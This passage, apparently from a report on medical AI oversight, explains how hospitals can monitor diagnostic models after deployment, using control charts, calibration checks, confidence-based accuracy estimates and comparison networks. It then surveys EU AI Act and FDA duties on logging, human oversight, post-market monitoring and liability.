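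Automation bias could explain the rise, but so could readers learning that the program was usually right. The study had no ground truth to distinguish the two. No individual reader's change was large enough to trigger an alarm. The two sites differed in their readers' experience and workload. Li and Plebani list frequent overrides as a warning sign, but unusually few overrides could be one too.

Routine work produces better labels for some programs. At the Mayo Clinic, staff correct the organ outlines that several programs draw. For three of these programs, Cook and colleagues keep the corrected outlines and use them to look for causes of error. Staff rarely correct a diagnosis of "no tumour" in this way.

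### Control charts

Even if a hospital has labels, its accuracy figures fluctuate. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 program whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 within that time. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, helps to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation by adding up the evidence from one patient to the next. It starts at S₀ = 0 and follows the recursion

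Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

The chart raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The weight wₜ is positive after an error and negative after a correct result. If p is the normal chance of an error for this patient, and the hospital wants to detect when the odds of an error have multiplied by R, the usual weights are

after an error: w = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

after a correct result: w = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

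With an expected error rate (p) of 10% and a chart set to detect a doubling of the odds of error (R = 2), each error adds 0.60 to the running score S and each correct result subtracts 0.10. S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of correct results does not delay a later alarm. If the model is right about the first patient, wrong about the next two, right about the fourth and wrong about the fifth, S is 0, 0.60, 1.20, 1.10 and 1.70. With an alarm limit of 3, detecting a doubling of the odds would take on the order of 100 patients. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

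The chart can only use results that have arrived, so if biopsies take six weeks, the first evidence of a problem also takes six weeks. A chart of sensitivity for a disease with 1% prevalence also gets only about one new entry per 100 examinations.

FAMOS didn't have to wait for diagnoses because it charted the programs' outputs instead of their errors. For each finding, it estimated the chance of a positive output from the patient's age and sex, then checked whether the odds had doubled or halved. Across 898 X-rays at one site, most charts stayed within their limits, but one program began to report a type of lung opacity more often and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other began to report more masses in the middle of the chest.

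Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some of these signals may be due to chance. Even a real change in the outputs could mean that more patients had the disease, not that the program had become less accurate. The researchers could not repeat the analysis at the second site because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before they tried to retrieve it.

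### Tracking calibration

A hospital can check calibration by comparing the number of cases that the scores predict with the number that occur. The predicted number is the sum of the scores p, and its standard deviation is

√(sum of p(1 − p))

If 200 patients each have a score of 0.15, the hospital should expect 30 cases, with a standard deviation of about 5. If 45 patients turn out to have the disease, the scores are almost certainly too low. Scores that are too high for some patients and too low for others can cancel out in this total, so hospitals should also compare predicted and observed rates within groups of patients with similar scores. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these rates, weighted by group size.

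A model calibrated at one hospital may need recalibrating at another. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on a collection from a different hospital system. For collapsed lung, the AUROC of the network with CheXNet's design fell from 0.935 to 0.810. The researchers had also tried to improve calibration by dividing the sigmoid's input by a constant, which they chose using 202 images from the original collection. At the new hospital system, this did not clearly reduce the calibration error of either network for either of the two diseases tested. In the worst case, the error stayed at 0.181.

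Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the adjustment made both networks more confident in their wrong answers. This was inevitable because every T they chose was below 1, and dividing z by such a number moves it further from zero, which makes the network more confident in all its answers. Their finding that an adjustment based on one hospital's patients did not help at another is more informative.

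### Accuracy estimated from the model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its scores alone are enough to estimate its accuracy. Suppose four patients have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The model calls the first two patients sick, with a 90% and an 80% chance of being right. It calls the other two healthy, with a 70% and a 90% chance of being right. The expected accuracy is the average:

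(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 82.5%

The same scores also give an estimate of sensitivity. They add up to 2.1 expected sick patients (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1). The patients the model flags account for 1.7 of these (0.9 + 0.8), so the estimated sensitivity is 81%.

These estimates can detect a decline in accuracy if new images make the model less confident, but they fail when calibration drifts. Suppose a new scanner leaves a mark that raises scores, and only 60% of patients with scores of 0.8 or 0.9 now have the disease. The true expected accuracy is then (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4, or 70%, but the estimate is still 82.5%.

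*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a method meant to make such estimates more reliable. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so MOVAL uses labelled data from the original source to adjust the confidence separately for each class. It then combines several measures of confidence.

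The researchers tested MOVAL on two sets of everyday photographs, with many artificial distortions, and on skin-lesion images from seven outside collections. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The average error was 8.1 points for AUROC and 15.8 for sensitivity. If MOVAL estimates that a model finds 90% of melanomas, an error of average size could mean the model finds only 74%. The method is much better at estimating overall accuracy than how many sick patients a model misses, which usually matters more in medicine.

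### Disagreement with other networks

Hospitals can also compare a model with other models that do the same task. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this at Stanford for a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain. The program gives only a yes or no answer and marks suspicious slices, and its maker has not disclosed its design or training data. The researchers trained five other networks on 18,370 public head CT scans and compared their answers with the program's on 2,919 scans from Stanford:

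| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks gave the same answer as the program | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network gave a different answer | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong in 35% of cases where at least one network gave a different answer, and in 9% of cases where none did. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning. The 138 shared errors are a small percentage of cases, as Fang and colleagues say, but they make up 23% of the program's errors. In these cases, a radiologist who relied on the networks would have been more confident in a wrong answer.

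The study's breakdown of these cases adds up to its total of 1,315 scans with bleeding only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the program's answers. On that reading, the program missed the bleeding in 532 scans, and all five networks also missed it in 117 of those. The shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it. Networks trained on similar images may share such mistakes.

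The researchers also estimated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists looked more closely at cases with strong disagreement. When the program reported no bleeding, they flagged the scan only if all five networks disagreed. If 30% of patients had bleeding, these reviews would improve accuracy by 3.4%, and 1.1% of cases would be reviewed unnecessarily. If 5% had bleeding, accuracy would improve by only 0.41%, and 1.4% of cases would be reviewed unnecessarily. Both estimates assume that radiologists correct every error they are shown, which is doubtful given studies of automation bias.

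Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the rate of disagreement over time. A sudden rise would justify an investigation, but it would not show whether the program or the five networks had become less accurate. If a new scanner affected them all in the same way, the rate might not rise.

### Who acts on an alarm

Feng and colleagues describe a quality assurance team that investigates each alarm and decides what to correct, such as the model or the software that supplies its data. The team also needs the authority to stop the model. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a program. The article distinguishes between overriding one result, suspending the program across a unit and deciding that it is safe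 to restart. Different people may need to make these decisions, since a radiologist can reject a result immediately but may know nothing about the other patients.

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends a designated owner for monitoring and "stop rules" fixed in advance. These rules have to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80% and measures 84% on 100 cases. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true figure could be 77%. The hospital would keep using the model if its rule requires proof that the model falls short before suspending it, but would suspend the model if its rule requires proof of adequate performance. The second rule is safer only if the hospital has a good alternative, such as enough radiologists to read the scans without delay.

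A suspended model can return to silent running so the hospital can keep measuring its accuracy without exposing patients to its errors. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for removing a system that keeps underperforming or whose maker stops supporting it. If a hospital cannot monitor a system that changes over time, the paper suggests a licence that expires after a short period unless the system passes a new validation.

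Many hospitals do not collect the evidence needed for such a decision. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator, the FDA.

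Published accounts of hospitals retiring a model are also rare. Cook and colleagues describe one case at the Mayo Clinic, involving a program that outlined the prostate for radiotherapy. Its weekly runs fell to zero after the clinic's computer systems changed, and the clinic retired it because another model could already do the job. Hospitals do not always replace an inaccurate model quickly. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model, four years after its critical validation and three years after the release of its successor.

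## What must manufacturers and hospitals record and monitor?

Laws in the European Union and the United States mostly require evidence that a diagnostic model performs well, along with records of how its manufacturer built it and monitors it. With few exceptions, they do not require anyone to explain why the model gave a patient a particular result. The EU has passed more detailed rules for AI, but they do not apply to most diagnostic software until August 2028.

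### What European law requires now

Diagnostic software must already comply with two EU regulations from 2017, one on medical devices and one on laboratory tests. Programs that inform a diagnosis from a scan nearly always fall into class IIa or higher, on a scale from I to III. Before selling such a program, the manufacturer must have it reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check devices. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence, and the software must perform repeatably, reliably and as intended. A network can meet all these conditions without anyone knowing how it reaches its scores.

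After the sale, the manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs and update its safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes. Under the 2017 text, it must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if a patient died. Indirect harm counts, so missing a pneumonia could qualify if it delayed treatment. The regulations only tell governments to encourage hospitals to report incidents, although some countries require them to.

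The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties specific to AI. It treats a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's approval and either is an AI system or depends on one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties for such devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

| Duty in the AI Act | What it demands | When it reaches most diagnostic devices |
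|---|---|---|
| Staff training (Article 4) | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Already applies |
| Event logs (Article 12) | Records | 2 August 2028 |
| Information for users (Article 13) | Performance figures, limitations and instructions | 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People able to interpret and override the output | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Data on performance | In practice, 2 August 2028 |
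| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Some reasons | Not at all, in most cases |

Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the provision that makes medical devices high-risk does not start until 2028. The amendment also weakened the duty on staff training. Hospitals and manufacturers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

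The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

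### Duties that could still shrink

Even in 2028, some devices will be exempt from the new duties. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same model are exempt too. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old design even if its accuracy has declined and a redesign would help. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this will include systems intended for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

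The European Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. These could include the requirements on logs, user information and human oversight. It cannot use this power to limit hospitals' duties as users, which are in a separate article.

Device makers nearly got a much larger exemption. In March 2026, the Parliament adopted a position that would have moved medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* from IPN, a Portuguese technology institute. The final text moved only machinery.

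Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only gave the EU more time. That is a fair description of the delay, but the exemption for existing designs makes a real difference to a company with a device on the market by the deadline.

### What the logs must contain

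From August 2028, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under the rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help the manufacturer monitor the system after sale and users monitor its operation.

The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. Because the list doesn't cover a pneumonia detector, its manufacturer might argue that a time, a version number and an error code are enough, although nobody could use them to rerun a patient's image. MedLog, the proposed standard with nine fields for each use, would record much more.

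The Act also requires manufacturers and hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for diagnosis, because a patient may not learn for a year or more that a program missed a small lung tumour. By then, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the record. Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the product, not what happened to individual patients.

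### Information for users and human oversight

*Recital 72*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's introductory text, gives "opacity and complexity" as the reason for requiring transparency. The duty itself is vaguer, requiring a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*).

The instructions must include the system's accuracy, the conditions that may reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. This information would have helped a buyer of the pneumothorax model that did worse on patients without a chest drain, but only if the manufacturer had tested for that difference. Information that helps to explain an output is required only "where applicable", so a network that offers no explanations could still comply.

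Human oversight depends partly on this information. *Article 14* of the AI Act, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires manufacturers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limitations, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the manufacturer and the user.

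A warning in the manual may satisfy the manufacturer's part of this duty without helping doctors reject wrong results. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, questions how much protection a doctor's brief glance at an X-ray provides, according to Health Data Management. A hospital has to know what the doctor should look for and audit whether the review catches serious errors.

### Monitoring after sale, and data on race

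Article 72 requires the manufacturer to follow a plan for monitoring the system's performance. The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for this plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Manufacturers can therefore adapt the plan to their products, but their results will be harder to compare.

The amendment also helps auditors by letting hospitals process sensitive data, such as a patient's ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Before, the Act allowed only manufacturers of high-risk systems to do this. The amendment does not require hospitals to look for bias.

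To use this permission, the hospital must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. It must not let other parties access the sensitive data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. These rules protect patients, but they could make it difficult for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis and check the results.

### The right to an explanation

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, whereas medical devices usually count as high-risk because they need a notified body's approval.

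The woman whose pneumonia the imaginary model missed would probably have no right to an explanation under this article. She might have one if a program had instead decided how urgently the emergency department should treat her, because Annex III includes emergency triage. The hospital would then have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it could say that the doctor relied on a low score without showing what produced the score. EU data protection law also gives a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but mainly when no human is meaningfully involved.

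### Many ways to comply

Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, reviewed EU and international rules for AI that reads medical images. They found that the rules can be met with a wide range of technical measures, which vary in effectiveness. They found hardly any rules written specifically for such systems, and almost no binding international rules.

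Parchmann and her colleagues note that explainability, for example, has no agreed definition and that the available methods vary in usefulness. Robustness also has several meanings, and a system's accuracy need only be "appropriate". The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity, but the review cites an experiment in which deliberately altered X-rays cut a COVID-19 model's accuracy from 96.5% to 10.1%. Defences against such attacks exist, but attackers keep adapting to them.

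The review describes explanations as mandatory in the EU for people who receive AI-based decisions, which is too broad given the limits of Article 86. The review also does not cover the 2026 amendment, because its document search took place in April and May 2025.

Parchmann and colleagues list external auditability as a recommendation, not a duty, but a notified body does some of an auditor's work. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, it will be able to examine the training and test data and demand further tests. If all other reasonable means fail, it can also ask for access to the trained model. This could give it every kind of access an auditor needs, but only to check whether the product complies. If the standard is only "appropriate" accuracy, the notified body can examine a mediocre model thoroughly and still certify it.

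### Clearance in the United States

Most AI devices reach the US market through FDA clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a program that reads X-rays, the main evidence is usually its accuracy on stored images with known diagnoses. Some manufacturers also test how well doctors do with and without the program. The FDA reviews this evidence but generally does not require an explanation of individual scores. Riskier devices go through a stricter process called premarket approval.

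Lunde (2026) searched for further evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and many had small, uniform groups of patients. Lunde blames this partly on the clearance process, since a company that only has to match an existing device has little reason to pay for a large trial.

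The other 1,323 devices may also have been tested, because manufacturers submit test results that never appear in a trial registry, and the search could have missed trials registered under another product name. Some devices only sharpen images or measure organs, so a trial of death rates would make little sense for them. Even so, it is striking that only three of the 1,357 devices have evidence about whether patients end up better off.

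A 2016 US law gives some manufacturers an incentive to explain their software's recommendations. Under this law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, but a program that works from written records might, and its maker would then avoid FDA review. However, the experiments on written reasoning show that a model can give a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it produced its answer.

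### Updates approved in advance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. This discourages manufacturers from retraining a model to correct drift, so since 2022 the law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

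The maker of the imaginary pneumonia model might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require each new version to reach 80% sensitivity on a fixed test set, overall and for each scanner. If a version passed, the company could release it without another submission.

The protocol also has to prevent the company from passing by luck. Suppose that an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tries ten of them. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

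1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Limiting the number of attempts, or using new test images for each one, would reduce this risk. The plan again concerns performance, and neither the company nor the FDA has to know which features the retrained network uses.

### Generative devices

A program that reports one finding can be wrong in only two ways, but a program that writes a whole report can make errors that nobody listed in advance. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is a request for advice and creates no new duties. By early November, patients, health care providers and device companies had submitted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

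### Model information in health records software

Some models come with a hospital's electronic health records software, as Epic's sepsis model did. A 2024 federal rule requires makers of certified records software to give users information about the predictive models they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including the intended use, the training data, the results of external tests and plans for updates. With this information, a hospital could have asked early how Epic defined sepsis and where it had tested the model.

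The rule requires disclosure, but not a minimum accuracy or reasons for individual predictions. In December 2025 the government proposed removing the list. A hospital that wants this information is therefore safer if it writes the listed items into its contract with the supplier.

### Incident reports and registries

US manufacturers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries, but do not have to report malfunctions.

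These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may never find out, or may blame the radiologist who read the same scan. Reports also rarely show how often an error occurs. Ten reported misses could be out of 50 tumours or 5,000.

Health Data Management reports that ECRI has extended its network for reporting device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports. ECRI also has an FDA contract, which it announced on 3 December under a headline about monitoring AI devices' real-world performance (ECRI, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had described an earlier stage of the work, in which ECRI would look for hospitals to help develop a method for measuring performance over time. He did not give a timetable or contract value, or name any hospitals.

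Schabacker also said that "There can't be any black boxes", but he was asking for disclosure of which kinds of patients the training and test data represent, which he compared to a nutrition label. A manufacturer could disclose all of this even if no one could interpret how the network reaches a diagnosis.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects programs' outputs together with details of the scans and information from radiologists' reports. Participating practices can compare their results with other practices' and may notice that a program does worse on a certain scanner. Participation is voluntary, and the comparison is limited by its use of radiology reports as ground truth.

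### The traceability dossier

Li and Plebani propose collecting the records for each model in a digital traceability dossier. It would provide records, not reasons. The table shows how each part might help to investigate the missed pneumonia:

| Part of the dossier | Possible use in the investigation |
|---|---|
| Intended use and clinical setting | Check whether the maker designed the model for emergency patients |
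| Development and validation data | Find out whether they included faint shadows behind the heart |
| Labels and features | See whether labels came from reports that often omit such shadows |
| Model and software versions | Identify what produced the score of 0.11 |
| Performance and uncertainty methods | Judge how reliable the stated sensitivity is |
| Records of validation, monitoring and changes | Discover that the hospital had raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 |

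If a model uses laboratory results, the dossier should also list the substance measured, unit, measurement procedure and instrument for each input. It should include the calibration status, the normal range and any known uncertainty. It should also state whether the results are standardised, meaning they trace back to a common reference, or only harmonised, meaning laboratories have adjusted their methods to agree without one. With these entries, Clalit's staff could have seen at once that a new test kit differed from the one used for the model's training data.

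Li and Plebani want every release to have a locked version and a record of the data and software behind it. Retraining the model, moving its threshold or changing how inputs reach it should prompt a reassessment of its performance. For a tool that helps organise laboratory work, local checks, documentation and monitoring may be enough. A high-risk model would usually also need independent external validation, stated uncertainty and formal control of changes.

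They accept that privacy and trade secrets will limit what a dossier can contain, and that documentation cannot replace testing at each site. Documentation also does not settle who is liable for an error.

### Who answers for a failure

In Europe, the manufacturer is responsible for its product's design, documentation and monitoring. Under the AI Act, the hospital will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

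A hospital can also take on the manufacturer's role by accident. If it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to diagnose patients, it gives the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose and may become its legal provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must then supply documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But the developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, so a sentence in the terms of use could leave the hospital responsible for a model it cannot examine.

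A revised EU directive on product liability will strengthen the position of patients who sue. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. Patients must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. An opaque model can therefore be a legal risk for its maker, even though no regulator required the maker to explain it.

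In the United States, responsibility depends largely on state law. Patients can sue a doctor for careless treatment or a manufacturer for a defective product. FDA clearance generally does not block such claims, but premarket approval often does. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, the groups argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

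The manufacturer is better placed to do anything that requires access to the weights or training data. But it usually cannot see which patients came back with the disease, and a hospital can change a threshold without telling the manufacturer. The right threshold can also differ greatly between health systems, as it did for Epic's second sepsis model, and the manufacturer needs data from each system to work it out.
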